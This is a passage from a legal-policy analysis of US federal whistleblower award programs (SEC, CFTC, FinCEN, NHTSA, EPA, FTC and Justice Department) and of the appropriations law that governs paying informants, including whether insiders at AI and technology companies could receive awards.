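She would not have received any of it yet. FinCEN has accepted tips since May 2021, but by April 2026 it had not announced any awards, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026). FinCEN cannot pay anyone until it finalizes the proposed rule. The public had until June 1, 2026 to comment, and the rule was still not final six months later, so anyone who sent a tip in the first month has waited five and a half years.

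People kept sending tips anyway. The number of new tips rose more than sixfold between the first and second years, then nearly doubled in the third. Applications for awards have followed about 3 percent of the tips. It isn't clear why FinCEN took more than five years to propose a rule. The American Banker opinion piece *Fincen's Failure to Write Whistleblower Rules Damages Its Mission* partly blames understaffing, and notes that FinCEN had 244 employees in November 2025, 31 fewer than a year earlier. But much of the delay came before those losses.

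Under the proposed rule, FinCEN would pay the full 30 percent whenever that came to $15 million or less, unless something counted against the whistleblower. The SEC's equivalent limit is $5 million. If FinCEN adopts the rule unchanged, the analyst could expect the full $12 million. She could appeal a refusal to a federal court of appeals, but not the amount of an award.

In 2010 Congress gave the SEC 270 days to write its rules. It set no deadline for FinCEN, though one might not have helped. In December 2015 Congress authorized NHTSA to pay employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers who report serious safety defects or violations, and told it to write rules within 18 months. NHTSA issued the final rule in December 2024, seven and a half years late.

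Meanwhile, in November 2021, NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported in 2016 that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were mishandling recalls of defective engines. The award was 30 percent, the maximum, of the $81 million in cash penalties the two companies had paid. NHTSA could pay without a rule and FinCEN cannot, probably because their statutes are worded differently. Congress directed the Treasury to pay awards "under regulations" that the Treasury would write, but put no such condition on NHTSA's power to pay.

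The Hyundai and Kia award is the best evidence that agencies can be generous even when awards are discretionary. NHTSA had no duty to pay Kim anything and had not finished its rules, but it paid him as much as the law allowed. The SEC's old bounties were also always at the maximum. But another engineer at another carmaker could not have relied on NHTSA to do the same for her, because she would have known only that it had been generous once, in a prominent case.

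### When the fund runs short

CFTC whistleblowers have had both a mandatory award and final rules since 2011, but they ran into trouble over the Customer Protection Fund, which pays the awards. The CFTC can add penalties to this fund only while its balance is $100 million or less, a third of the SEC's limit. The fund also pays the staff who handle the tips.

In 2021, the CFTC was preparing to award nearly $200 million to one whistleblower whose help had been extremely useful. The award was about twice what the fund would ordinarily hold, and paying it could have left the whistleblower office with no money for salaries. That July, Congress set aside up to $10 million in a separate account to keep the office running.

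*300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026), an article on the law firm blog Subject to Inquiry, reports that Congress has repeatedly had to make emergency fixes to the cap. In fiscal 2025 the CFTC awarded only about $4.6 million despite receiving more than 1,600 tips, which the article attributes largely to the cap. That may be right, although the timing of a few large cases can easily produce one bad year in a program of this size. Later in 2026 the CFTC announced ten awards worth over $150 million, which would fit the article's explanation if the agency had been delaying large payments rather than refusing them.

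A mandatory award therefore still depends on the agency having enough money to pay it. The SEC's larger fund has not had this problem so far, and FinCEN's has not yet received a claim.

### A $10,000 ceiling

Some awards are too small to affect anyone's decision to report. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may pay up to $10,000 to a person whose information leads to a criminal conviction or a civil penalty. The payment is discretionary, and Congress must appropriate money for it. If a tip led to a $100 million penalty, the informant could receive at most $10,000, whereas a 10 percent minimum would give her at least $10 million.

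An award this small is not enough to justify giving up an engineering career. It might compensate a neighbor for photographing a factory's chimney at night, and perhaps Congress had that kind of informant in mind. But an employee of the factory is much more likely to know whether it has falsified its emissions records, and she has far more to lose by reporting it.

The table compares these awards as they stand in December 2026. The percentages are shares of the money collected.

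| Agency and statute | Threshold | Award | Must it pay? | Source of money | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, 15 U.S.C. 78u-6 | Sanctions over $1 million | 10–30% | Yes | Investor Protection Fund | Court of appeals, except on an amount within the range |
| CFTC, 7 U.S.C. 26 | Sanctions over $1 million | 10–30% | Yes | Customer Protection Fund | Court of appeals |
| IRS, 26 U.S.C. 7623(b) | Over $2 million in dispute; income test for individuals | 15–30%, with exceptions | Yes | Money collected in the case | Tax Court |
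| IRS, 26 U.S.C. 7623(a) | None | No percentage in the statute | No | Money collected in the case | Generally none |
| FinCEN, 31 U.S.C. 5323 | Sanctions over $1 million | 10–30% | Yes, once its rule is final | Financial Integrity Fund | Court of appeals, except on the amount |
| NHTSA, 49 U.S.C. 30172 | Sanctions over $1 million | 10–30% if it pays | No | Money collected in the case | Court of appeals |
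| EPA, 42 U.S.C. 7413(f) | A conviction or civil penalty | Up to $10,000 | No | Appropriations | None in the statute |

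## Can an agency pay awards without a specific law?

Congress passed a statute for every award in that table. Neither the FTC nor BIS has its own award statute. If such agencies could pay informants from their ordinary budgets, their leaders could start award programs without waiting for Congress. The argument that agencies cannot do this is as follows.

1. An agency may spend public money only if Congress has appropriated it, and only for the purpose Congress chose.
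2. An agency that collects a penalty must deposit it in the Treasury.
3. A general enforcement budget does not cover a promised share of penalties.
4. Therefore, an agency needs a specific statute to pay percentage awards.

The first two premises are well established. The third is roughly right about percentage awards, but an agency can sometimes legally pay an informant without a specific law.

### Three limits on spending and one on keeping

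The first premise rests on three laws. Under the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. The Supreme Court drew the consequence in 1976, in a passage that opens GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004): spending is proper only when Congress has authorized it, so it isn't enough for an agency to show that nobody has forbidden it. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, issues decisions on whether particular payments are lawful. The manual collects those decisions and is not itself a source of law.)

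The second law is the purpose statute of 1809, now 31 U.S.C. 1301(a), which limits each appropriation to the purposes Congress made it for. An agency cannot ignore that limit to save money. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017), a later edition of one part of the manual, gives an example. The Federal Aviation Administration had the power to build its own access roads, but it could not help pay to improve a county road instead, even though that would have been much cheaper.

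The third is the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending or committing more than Congress has appropriated. It is a particular problem for percentage awards because nobody knows in advance how large a penalty will be. Suppose an agency with a budget of $50 million promises an informant 30 percent of whatever it collects. If it then collects $200 million, it would owe her $60 million, which is more than its entire budget.

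The second premise comes from 31 U.S.C. 3302(b), which requires an official who receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, "without deduction for any charge or claim." An agency that collects a $10 million penalty therefore cannot set aside $1 million for the informant and deposit the other $9 million. The SEC and CFTC can keep some penalties in their award funds only because Congress made exceptions for them.

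But section 3302(b) only governs where the penalty goes. The agency could deposit the full $10 million and then pay the informant $1 million from its own operating budget. Whether it may do that depends on the third premise.

### Essential information and helpful information

Congress doesn't list every expense when it funds an agency. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for instance, gets a single appropriation for its "necessary expenses." GAO decides what such a phrase covers by using the necessary-expense doctrine, which has three tests. The expense must contribute directly to the purpose of the appropriation, no law may prohibit it, and no other appropriation or funding scheme may already provide for it.

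A "necessary" expense doesn't have to be indispensable, but it must be more than desirable or even important. For example, an appropriation for a monument at George Washington's birthplace also covered an iron fence to protect the monument, although the monument could presumably have stood without one.

Under GAO's test, an agency can use a general appropriation to pay an informer if the information is essential to enforcing the law. If the information is only helpful, the agency needs more explicit authority from Congress. GAO admits that this distinction is hard to apply, and its own decisions have not been entirely consistent.

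In 1929 the Comptroller General worried that rewards often bear little relation to the information's value, which makes them look like gifts. He allowed the reward at issue but told agencies to ask Congress for specific authority in the future. GAO's *B-79173 October 18, 1948* (1948) applied that rule to a pilot's reward. The Civil Aeronautics Administration had offered $1,000 to whoever found one of its planes, which had crashed in the mountains near Boulder, Colorado, killing three employees. Captain Philip Packer found it four months later. The agency wanted to pay him from its salaries-and-expenses account, part of which it could use to help distressed people in remote places. GAO refused because the account wasn't specifically available for rewards and there was almost no chance of finding survivors after so long.

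GAO allowed payments more readily when the information concerned crimes. In 1951 the Treasury wanted to shorten its appropriations by deleting a phrase that let its customs, tax and narcotics bureaus buy information and evidence. It asked whether they could keep buying it without the phrase, and pointed out that informers usually want something in return. In GAO's *B-106230 November 30, 1951* (1951), the Comptroller General agreed that such payments could be essential to enforcement, so money for "necessary expenses" covered them. In GAO's *B-117628 January 21, 1954* (1954), he let the Commerce Department pay undisclosed informers about export violations. The Export Control Act of 1949 didn't mention such payments, but it did authorize the department to obtain confidential information. In 1971 GAO approved Forest Service rewards for information about arson, timber theft and vandalism. The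 next year it let the service pay informants to vouch for an undercover agent to the suspects.

So an agency can pay for information from its general budget. But the agencies in these decisions all had a particular body of law to enforce, and GAO notes that it would decide differently for an agency without specific enforcement authority. In 2000, GAO similarly found that the Department of Housing and Urban Development could not spend its appropriations on buying back guns, but that its inspector general could, because that office had authority to fight violent crime in public housing.

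### Why a percentage is harder to justify

As GAO describes them, none of those decisions allowed an agency to pay someone a share of a penalty when its only authority was its general budget. There are a few reasons to think GAO would not allow it.

One is the worry from 1929. A share depends on how much the wrongdoer pays, which may have little to do with how much the informant contributed. (One could answer that information about a bigger fraud is worth more to the government. That is true on average, but it doesn't do much for an agency that has to justify a particular payment of several million dollars.)

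Another is in GAO's classic 1927 statement of the doctrine, under which an agency cannot infer permission for an expense if Congress has habitually authorized that kind of expense specifically. Congress has done so with rewards, and GAO's examples include statutes on bald eagles, endangered species, Antarctic conservation, postal crimes and atomic weapons. Congress has also chosen between shares and other payments before. An 1872 law, quoted in a US Supreme Court opinion, repealed informers' shares of certain tax penalties and let the tax commissioner pay informers from appropriated money instead.

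However, a reward statute doesn't prove that the agency would have lacked authority to pay rewards without it, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt. The Forest Service got GAO's approval for rewards in 1971 without a specific reward law. It also has such a law, the United States Code's *Reward for information leading to arrest and conviction for violating laws*, which lets the Secretary of Agriculture pay rewards from forest-protection appropriations.

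Tax rewards are the best test of the third premise, because the IRS long paid percentage awards out of its annual budget. In 1977 a lawyer offered the IRS information about an unidentified taxpayer on behalf of a client who refused to be named. The client wanted an agreed fee, payable only after the IRS collected the unpaid taxes. Keller (1977), the Deputy Comptroller General, approved the arrangement in *Contracts with Agents for Unnamed Informants*. He concluded that the IRS would owe nothing, and need not record any commitment, until it collected the taxes, evaluated the information and decided to pay. The money could then come from its ordinary enforcement appropriation.

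An agency can thus pay a contingent award without a dedicated fund, and without violating the Antideficiency Act when it makes the offer. But the IRS also had a statute, descended from the 1867 law on tax informants, and Keller relied on it. The third premise would be more accurate if it said that a general budget can fund a percentage award but probably can't give an agency the authority to promise one, and the conclusion would still follow.

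### Four ways to pay one informant

Suppose Commerce Department investigators want the tester's shipping records of the reseller's chip sale, described in fact (B), and the reseller eventually pays a $20 million penalty.

**A small payment.** The investigators offer her $5,000 from their investigations budget. This is probably lawful, since GAO approved the same kind of payment by the same department in 1954. Congress has since replaced that era's export law, so the department's lawyers would have to check that the current statute and appropriation are as broad as the earlier ones.

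They would also have to make the offer before she hands over the records. When an agency relies on the necessary-expense doctrine, GAO generally requires an offer that both sides know about, because people can't make the government owe them money by volunteering. In 1967 a taxpayer named Clark sent information to GAO and wanted an award. Weitzel, the Assistant Comptroller General, replied that he knew of no authority to pay him. GAO has occasionally inferred an offer from the circumstances. In 1924 it allowed payment to a member of a gang of whiskey thieves, reasoning that such a man would not have talked without an understanding that he would be paid. A tester who emails her records to the department unprompted is in much the same position as Clark.

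**A share of the penalty.** The investigators promise her 10 percent, or $2 million. Section 3302(b) bars them from taking it out of the penalty. To pay it from their operating budget, they would need to persuade GAO that a general appropriation for enforcing export controls authorizes a payment that large, with the amount set by the reseller's penalty. I doubt they would succeed. The bill to reward reports of illegal chip exports would create a fund, so they wouldn't need to try.

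The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 lets agencies hold **prize competitions** to encourage innovations that would advance their work. The department could offer $100,000 for the best method of detecting smuggled chips, and the tester could enter. But it would be paying for her method, when it wants her evidence. A contest for the best tip about a smuggler would in effect be a reward, and GAO does not let agencies do indirectly what they may not do directly.

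GAO has also allowed agencies to offer some small prizes to get information they need. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration could give cash prizes to some of the fishermen who returned its fish tags, and the Public Buildings Service could hold a prize drawing to get people to fill in customer surveys. These cases didn't involve accusations, but they show that information can be necessary for purposes other than law enforcement.

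The investigators and the tester could sign **a contract**. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, can enforce some agreements with informers, as could the older Court of Claims. According to GAO, the appeals court above the Court of Federal Claims treated the IRS's reward program as an "indefinite reward offer" in *Merrick v. United States*. The informant responds to the offer by supplying information, but there is no enforceable contract until the two sides agree on the amount. Before then, the informant has no particular sum to sue for.

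An official who promises an award also needs the authority to do so. In *Chase v. United States* (1945), an informant said that two revenue agents had orally promised him 10 percent of the tax and penalties recovered. The Court of Claims held that the agents could not bind their Commissioner to that promise. The Commissioner's published offer was to pay what he deemed necessary, so the informant had no claim to a definite sum. The same court had upheld a reward offer in *Williams v. United States* (1876) because the tax commissioner had made it himself under a statute that gave him discretion to pay for detecting offenders.

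A contract therefore makes a payment more certain if the agency already has the power to make it, but it cannot create that power. A written agreement for $5,000 would protect the tester if the agency changed its mind. A written agreement for 10 percent of the penalty would have the same legal defect as the oral promise of a share.

### The FTC and the spammers

The FTC worked through many of these problems two decades ago, when Congress asked it to design a reward system for reports about spam. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which regulated commercial email, gave the FTC nine months to set out the system. The first person to identify a violator and supply the information that led to the collection of a civil penalty would receive at least 20 percent of the amount collected. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, had championed a bounty on spammers in the hope that skilled amateurs would find them.

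The FTC's *A CAN-SPAM Informant Reward System* (2004) was skeptical of rewards for reporting spam. The agency had interviewed 47 people and demanded data from seven internet providers with more than half of the consumer email market. It concluded that amateurs could seldom prove who had sent a message, because they had no power to subpoena records. Recipients were already forwarding about 300,000 pieces of spam to the FTC every day. If 1 percent of those came with a reward claim, the staff would have 3,000 claims a day to process. The people worth paying were insiders, such as a spammer's employees, associates and relatives, but they might have broken the law themselves, and the FTC cannot give anyone immunity from prosecution.

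The FTC also thought that a share of penalties would attract few of them. The maximum penalty was $11,000 per violation, so penalties for millions of emails could in theory be very large, but many spammers had hidden or spent their money, and courts consider a defendant's ability to pay. Most of the FTC's 63 spam cases had not involved civil penalties, because the agency had brought them under a different provision, which let it seek refunds for consumers or the surrender of profits. The FTC also noted that it had to send penalties to the Treasury, along with any surrendered profits it did not return to consumers or use for other relief.

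The FTC proposed that, if Congress wanted a reward system, rewards should be fixed sums paid from appropriations. It suggested about $100,000, and up to $250,000 in some cases, once a court had issued a final order against the spammer. The order could come from a settlement, as was true of well over 90 percent of the FTC's orders. The award would not depend on collecting any money.

If a court ordered a spammer to pay a $300,000 penalty and the government collected $50,000, an informant would get $10,000 under a 20 percent formula and $100,000 under the FTC's proposal. The FTC admitted it could not say with any certainty how much would be enough. One of its few points of comparison was Microsoft, which had offered $250,000 rewards for help catching people who wrote computer viruses and worms, and received a tip that led to an arrest over the Sasser worm.

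The FTC's other main recommendation works against this one. The agency wanted sole discretion over whether to pay, whom to pay and how much, with no court review, because it expected many people to fight over the same reward. But it also listed uncertainty among the things that keep insiders quiet. Awards would depend less on the spammer's finances, but insiders still couldn't be sure the agency would choose to pay them.

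The FTC could at least have argued from GAO's 1951 decision that it could pay a few informants from its ordinary budget without waiting for Congress. It had laws to enforce, and it said that insiders' evidence could greatly help its cases. But its own report would have made it awkward to claim that rewards were essential, because the FTC had brought 63 spam cases without a reward system and called the benefits of having one "unclear." It left the decision to Congress.

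Congress did not adopt the proposal. Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan later introduced a broader bill, the FTC Whistleblower Act of 2021, but it did not become law either. The FTC still has no authority to pay whistleblowers a share of what it collects.

### What a statute adds to permission

The Forest Service's one-sentence statute permits the agency to pay awards and identifies which appropriation to use. It doesn't specify how much an informant might get, whether the agency has to pay her or who will find out her name.

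A dedicated fund identifies an appropriation for awards and keeps them from competing with salaries and investigations in every year's budget. Five awards of $250,000 each would have cost the FTC $1.25 million, which Congress would have needed to provide in advance. But a fund that depends on penalties is little use to an agency whose targets can't pay them, which is why the FTC preferred appropriations. An agency also can't use its general budget just because a more specific source is inconvenient. GAO concluded in *Internal Revenue Service's Expenditures for Informant/Witness* (1975) that the IRS could use its enforcement appropriation to support a witness, except during periods when the witness qualified for support from the Justice Department.

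When a law requires an agency to pay an award, an informant can usually sue for it. The government is immune from suits for money unless it has consented to them, and informants had almost no recourse under the old tax reward. Courts have held that an informant who meets the terms of the customs law has an enforceable claim, even though the law provides only that the agency "may" pay up to 25 percent of what it recovers, with a cap of $250,000. The FTC cited customs cases such as *Hoch v. United States* as a warning, and urged Congress not to name a fixed sum that an informant would earn automatically.

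An agency has some control over confidentiality. The IRS could negotiate with a lawyer for an unnamed client, and Keller let the agency decide how widely to disclose the client's identity later. But a Treasury regulation required the client's true name before any payment, and Keller held that the IRS could not waive that requirement. The FTC suggested that Congress exempt informants' identities from the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which the public can request government records, because only Congress can add an exemption to it.

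Under a statute that makes awards mandatory, new agency leaders also can't withdraw the offer. An agency that pays rewards from its general budget can stop whenever new leaders decide to spend the money elsewhere, without asking Congress. People who have already supplied information have some protection, since GAO considers that the right to claim a reward vests when the informant performs the service. In 1926 it approved payment to the estate of a customs informant who had died before filing a claim. But if the amount was always up to the agency, the right to file a claim may not be worth much, and someone who is still deciding whether to report has no such right.

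### Which awards need a statute

An award paid out of the penalty always needs a statute, because only a statute can override section 3302(b). An award that the agency must pay whether or not its current leaders want to also needs one. A percentage award paid from the operating budget almost certainly needs one too, although the reasons are less direct. The tax cases show that this statute can be short and need not create a fund.

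A law enforcement agency may be able to pay a modest, fixed reward without a specific statute if the information is essential to its work, it offers the reward in advance and it has the money in its budget. Such a reward could help the agency buy shipping records, but it would be much less useful for persuading an engineer to risk her career, because the sums that might persuade her would be the hardest to defend as a necessary expense.

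The dangerous test result in fact (C) is a harder case. No one has broken a law, so an enforcement agency could hardly call the information essential to enforcement. If Congress funded an agency to study the hazards of advanced AI models, that agency might argue that it needs to know about dangerous test results just as the ocean agency needed its fish tags, and offer a small fixed payment for them. GAO's doubts about informers' rewards outside law enforcement weigh against this argument, as does the difference between returning a fish tag and disclosing an employer's secrets.

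An agency without an award statute may also be able to pay awards using powers Congress gave it for another purpose. The Justice Department's recent award programs rely on such powers, with money from forfeitures and the postal system.

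## How the Justice Department pays awards under existing powers

On August 1, 2024, the Justice Department's Criminal Division began offering whistleblowers a share of the property it takes from the companies they report. It relied on the Attorney General's existing power to pay for information out of an account of forfeited property. In July 2025, the department's Antitrust Division started a second program, using the Postal Service's power to pay rewards. A new fraud division started a third in October 2026, under a general power to pay rewards.

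### A share of forfeited property

Forfeiture is the government's power to take property that came from a crime or helped someone commit it. The Justice Department puts most of what it takes this way into the Assets Forfeiture Fund. Section 524(c) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General spend the Fund on "awards for information or assistance leading to a civil or criminal forfeiture" without Congress approving an amount each year. The department therefore has both the legal authority and the money to pay these awards, which the FTC lacks.

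The drawback is that there can be no award without a forfeiture. If a company pleaded guilty and paid a $100 million fine but forfeited nothing, the person who exposed it would get nothing from the Fund. A forfeiture can also be much smaller than the harm because, as Mondaq's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* points out, prosecutors can take only proceeds that came from the offense or were substantially involved in it.

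Under the Department of Justice's (2024) guidance for the pilot, the whistleblower's information must lead to a forfeiture of more than $1 million in net proceeds, meaning what remains after the government has covered its costs and fully compensated individual victims. Companies and public agencies that lost money can be compensated only after the whistleblower is paid. The department may award up to 30 percent of the first $100 million and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million, for a maximum of $50 million per case.

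Suppose a privately held company runs an online clinic that charges for scans no doctor ever read, and no other award program covers the scheme. An employee reports it. The company pays a $50 million fine and forfeits $32 million. The government spends $2 million on the forfeiture and returns $10 million to the patients, which leaves $20 million of the forfeited money. The department can award the employee up to $6 million. If it decides an award is appropriate and nothing counts against her, it presumes she should get the full 30 percent of the first $10 million, or $3 million. The private insurers that also paid for the scans share what is left.

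Under the SEC's formula, the fine and the patients' money would count too, and she could expect at least $8.2 million. Under the Justice Department's program, if the patients had lost $30 million instead of $10 million, all the money would have gone to them and she would have received nothing, even though she had exposed a worse fraud.

Congress also capped awards under section 524(c) at $500,000 or a quarter of what the government realizes from the property, whichever is less, unless the Attorney General personally approves a larger award and notifies the leaders of four congressional committees. The department's percentages can easily produce awards above this cap, and the employee's $3 million would need the Attorney General's approval.

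### Who can claim from the pilot

The pilot at first covered four subjects: crimes involving financial institutions, foreign bribery, bribery of American officials, and health care fraud that mainly hurt patients and private insurers. In May 2025 the department amended the guidance to fit the new administration's priorities. The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page now lists four more: fraud against the United States, trade and customs fraud, immigration offenses by companies, and corporate crimes involving sanctions, terrorism or cartels. The department could add subjects without asking Congress because it had written the original list itself.

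The original guidance excludes anyone who could have won an award from another program by reporting the same scheme there. The AI tester couldn't use the pilot for fact (A), for example, because the SEC's program already covers lies to investors. The pilot is also stricter with people who took part in the crime. The SEC may reduce their awards, but the Criminal Division pays them nothing unless their role was minimal.

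The Justice Department gives compliance staff somewhat better terms than the SEC does. They can report immediately if they reasonably believe it necessary to prevent a crime that is likely to harm national security, lead to violence or cause someone imminent physical harm. The SEC's comparable exception for preventing harm covers only financial injury to a company or its investors. The wider exception might help a compliance officer at an AI developer, but only if the danger came from a crime on the department's list.

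As at the SEC, an employee who reports inside the company first can receive a larger award and keep her place in line if she tells the department within 120 days. But she also risks losing the award, because a company that reports itself within 120 days of her complaint, before prosecutors contact it, may escape prosecution. If the government then collects no forfeiture, she receives no award.

### An award nobody can demand

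The Criminal Division copied much of its guidance from the SEC's rules but left out the duty to pay. It decides whether to make an award and how large, and the whistleblower cannot appeal. The division labeled the guidance an internal memorandum that gives nobody an enforceable right.

The pilot had probably paid no awards by October 2026, although it had received more than 1,000 submissions by December 12, 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Snitch Online*. In March 2026, National Law Review's *DOJ Pays First $1 Million Award Under New Antitrust Whistleblower Program* (2026) reported that the pilot had not yet made an award, and called this unsurprising because a tip can take a long time to lead to a forfeiture. That explanation is reasonable, but the delay in publishing claim forms is harder to explain. On October 6, 2026, more than two years after the launch, the division was still promising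 that the forms would be "available soon." Under its guidance, a whistleblower must file one within 90 days after the division publishes news of the forfeiture.

The pilot's three-year term ends in the summer of 2027, and the department has said it will decide then whether to extend or change it. An extension seems likely, because the pilot continued after a change of president and the current leadership has widened it and started two more programs. If the pilot does lapse, the department has promised to apply the rules that were in force when it received each tip. But a person who reports in 2027 might wait until 2031 for a forfeiture, and she could not go to court if officials then ignored that promise.

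### Borrowing the Postal Service's power

The Antitrust Division prosecutes companies that agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets, which are crimes under the Sherman Act. Its cases usually end in fines, which don't go into the Assets Forfeiture Fund. Federal law protects employees who report these crimes from retaliation, but Congress has never authorized the division to pay them.

The Postal Service can pay for information about "violations of law affecting the Postal Service, its revenues, or property" under 39 U.S.C. 404(a)(7), and another section lets it distribute part of the fines collected. The court in *Williams v. Wells Fargo & Co. Express* quoted an earlier postal law that gave informers half of the penalties for violations affecting the Post Office Department.

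In July 2025 the Antitrust Division signed a memorandum of understanding with the Postal Service and its inspector general. The division prosecutes, and the Postal Service supplies the legal power to pay. The Justice Department announced that the program would operate "under existing law and at no additional cost to the taxpayer," in a statement quoted in Willkie's *DOJ USPS Partner to Offer Millions to Whistleblowers in New Program* (2025). (The second half is true only in the sense that the money comes out of fines. The government could otherwise have kept it.)

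An award requires a conviction and a fine of at least $1 million, or a similar recovery under an agreement to defer or forgo prosecution, according to Mondaq's *Special Delivery*. A whistleblower can receive 15 to 30 percent, and several whistleblowers in one case can receive no more than 30 percent combined. No award is available if the division or the postal investigators already knew of the crime (Holland & Knight, 2025). The 15 percent minimum is weaker than the SEC's 10 percent minimum because the department can still decide to pay nothing.

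### Used cars and mailed documents

The department announced the first award, of $1 million, on January 29, 2026. The recipient had reported bid-rigging at a company owned by EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used vehicles. EBLOCK bought the company in November 2020 and failed to stop a scheme that continued there until February 2022, according to National Law Review's *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026). Employees shared confidential bids with a second company and coordinated their purchases. They also wrote software that placed fake bids in the names of real dealerships, without the dealers' knowledge. The scheme affected about $16 million of sales. EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine in return for a deferred prosecution, under which the government postpones pursuing the charges while the company meets certain conditions.

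The maximum award was 30 percent of $3.28 million, or $984,000, which the officials seem to have rounded up. The whistleblower may get more if other participants in the scheme pay fines.

Omeed Assefi, the official then speaking for the division, said that day that the program had produced a "frenzy of people coming forward" and that a criminal antitrust case without a whistleblower was "becoming a rarity." He was promoting his own program, however, and Mondaq's account of the speech includes no figures. The award is weak evidence that the program brings in new cases, because it came only about six months after the launch. That is fast for a criminal investigation, so the whistleblower might have come forward anyway.

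The scheme ran almost entirely on an auction website. Its connection to the Postal Service was that the companies had mailed documents about it.

### How much mail is enough?

Some lawyers conclude that almost any use of the mail is enough. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Antitrust Whistleblower Award* (2026) describes the required connection as limited and says it can be established in various ways. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Is Serious About New Criminal Whistleblower Programs Involving Fraud And Antitrust* (2026) suggests that any antitrust offense involving the mail may qualify. Both firms advise companies on compliance, which gives them some reason to stress the risk, but the EBLOCK award supports their reading.

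This reading fits poorly with the statute, which covers violations "affecting" the Postal Service, its revenues or its property. A conspirator who mails an invoice affects those revenues mainly by paying postage. Before the first award, Postal Times' *New DOJ Antitrust Postal Whistleblower Rewards Program* warned that the required connection to the Postal Service might limit awards to a narrow set of circumstances. A&O Shearman's *New DOJ USPS Whistleblower Rewards Program For Antitrust tips* likewise describes the program's purpose as stopping conduct that harms the Postal Service.

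EBLOCK may also be a less expansive precedent than it appears. The whistleblower's reports revealed both bid-rigging and mail fraud, which requires using the mail or a private carrier. In a simple price-fixing case, a mailed document may be unrelated to what makes the conduct criminal.

Suppose two AI companies agree over encrypted messages to cap their engineers' pay. Like an agreement to raise prices, an agreement between competing employers to hold down wages can violate the Sherman Act. The companies send job offers by email and pay salaries by bank transfer. After a recruiter reports them, they plead guilty and pay $20 million in fines. If the program covers the crime, she could receive $3 million to $6 million.

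The division could not rely on mailed documents, as it did for EBLOCK, because there are none. It might instead look for harm to the Postal Service. If the Postal Service buys AI software from the two companies, an agreement to raise the price of that software would cost it money. An agreement to pay engineers less would not directly cost it money, and lower pay elsewhere might even help the Postal Service if it hires engineers itself.

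The memorandum covers crimes that affect federal, state or local purchasing, so the division could also point out that the companies sell to government agencies. Holland & Knight found it unclear how closely such a crime must relate to the Postal Service's own purchases. But a memorandum between two agencies cannot expand a power that Congress gave one of them. The recruiter would probably have no valid claim, though on the broad reading a single job offer sent by post might create one. Congress probably did not intend a $3 million award to depend on whether an offer was sent by post.

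A broad reading could still survive for a long time, because few people have a reason to challenge it. The defendant owes the same fine whether or not the whistleblower gets a share, so it would have trouble showing that the award caused it injury. It would more likely use the payment to attack the whistleblower's credibility at trial. A whistleblower whom the division refuses to pay wants a broader reading. The more likely critics are GAO, Congress and the Postal Service's own inspector general, who signed the memorandum. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, wants Congress to settle the matter by making antitrust awards mandatory and enforceable in court.

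### A general power to pay rewards

The forfeiture and postal programs suggest that an agency can pay awards without a new statute only if an existing one provides a source of money and covers the relevant kind of wrongdoing. The Justice Department's third program complicates that conclusion.

On October 20, 2026, the department announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. It covers health care fraud and fraud on programs run by eight federal agencies, with an emphasis on hospices, home health care, day care and special services, according to the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). Whistleblowers get the money after prosecutors file and unseal the charges, without having to wait for a conviction. The fraud need not exceed any minimum amount. National Law Review's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower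 Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions* reports that the Treasury has committed $25 million, enough for at least 833 rewards.

The design resembles the FTC's 2004 proposal for spam informants, but its awards are much smaller. The whistleblower can still seek a larger award from another program.

Under 28 U.S.C. 530C(b)(1)(L), the Attorney General can pay publicly advertised rewards for assistance to the Justice Department. PolicyRisk's *§530C Authority to Use Available Funds* reproduces the text. Congress didn't limit these rewards to particular crimes or require a forfeiture or a fine. The money can come from the department's own funds or from any other executive agency. A reward generally cannot exceed $3 million except in terrorism cases, and courts cannot review a refusal to pay or the amount of a reward.

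President Trump described a much more generous program when he announced it. He said whistleblowers could receive 1 percent of the fraud they report, without a cap and without criminal charges, and that he would decide the awards himself, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump, Vance Offer Americans Potential Cash Rewards for Reporting Fraud*. One percent of a $1 billion fraud would be $10 million, more than three times the general limit. By law, either he or the Attorney General must personally approve any reward of $250,000 or more. At the event, Nick Shirley, a YouTuber who had alleged fraud at Minnesota child care centers, received a reported $10,000 check. The department's published rules require original information submitted in writing, and it isn't clear how his public video met them.

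Under this power, the department could advertise a reward for reports of wage-fixing and pay the recruiter up to $3 million, whether or not anyone had used the mail. It could do the same for illegal chip exports, and the Commerce Department could contribute the money. The power fits the tester's dangerous test result in fact (C) less well. Congress didn't say that the assistance must concern a crime, but the information would have to assist the Justice Department with work of its own.

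The FTC can't use this power to run an award program for its own civil cases, because the reward must be for help to the Justice Department. The Attorney General can also stop offering rewards as easily as he can start.

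## Which reports from technology and AI companies can earn an award today

No federal award law mentions AI. Whether an insider at a technology company can be paid depends on which law her employer broke and which agency enforces it, so two equally alarming reports can have very different chances of earning an award. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| What she reports | Is there an award? | Main condition or obstacle |
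|---|---|---|
| Misleading investors | Yes, from the SEC, which must pay | Sanctions above $1 million |
| False claims to federal customers | Yes, a share of a qui tam suit | The government can have the suit dismissed |
| Tax fraud | Yes, from the IRS | Mandatory only above $2 million in dispute |
| Sanctions evasion | Yes in law, from FinCEN | No payments until FinCEN finishes its rule |
| Vehicle defects | Perhaps, from NHTSA | Only for insiders at carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers |
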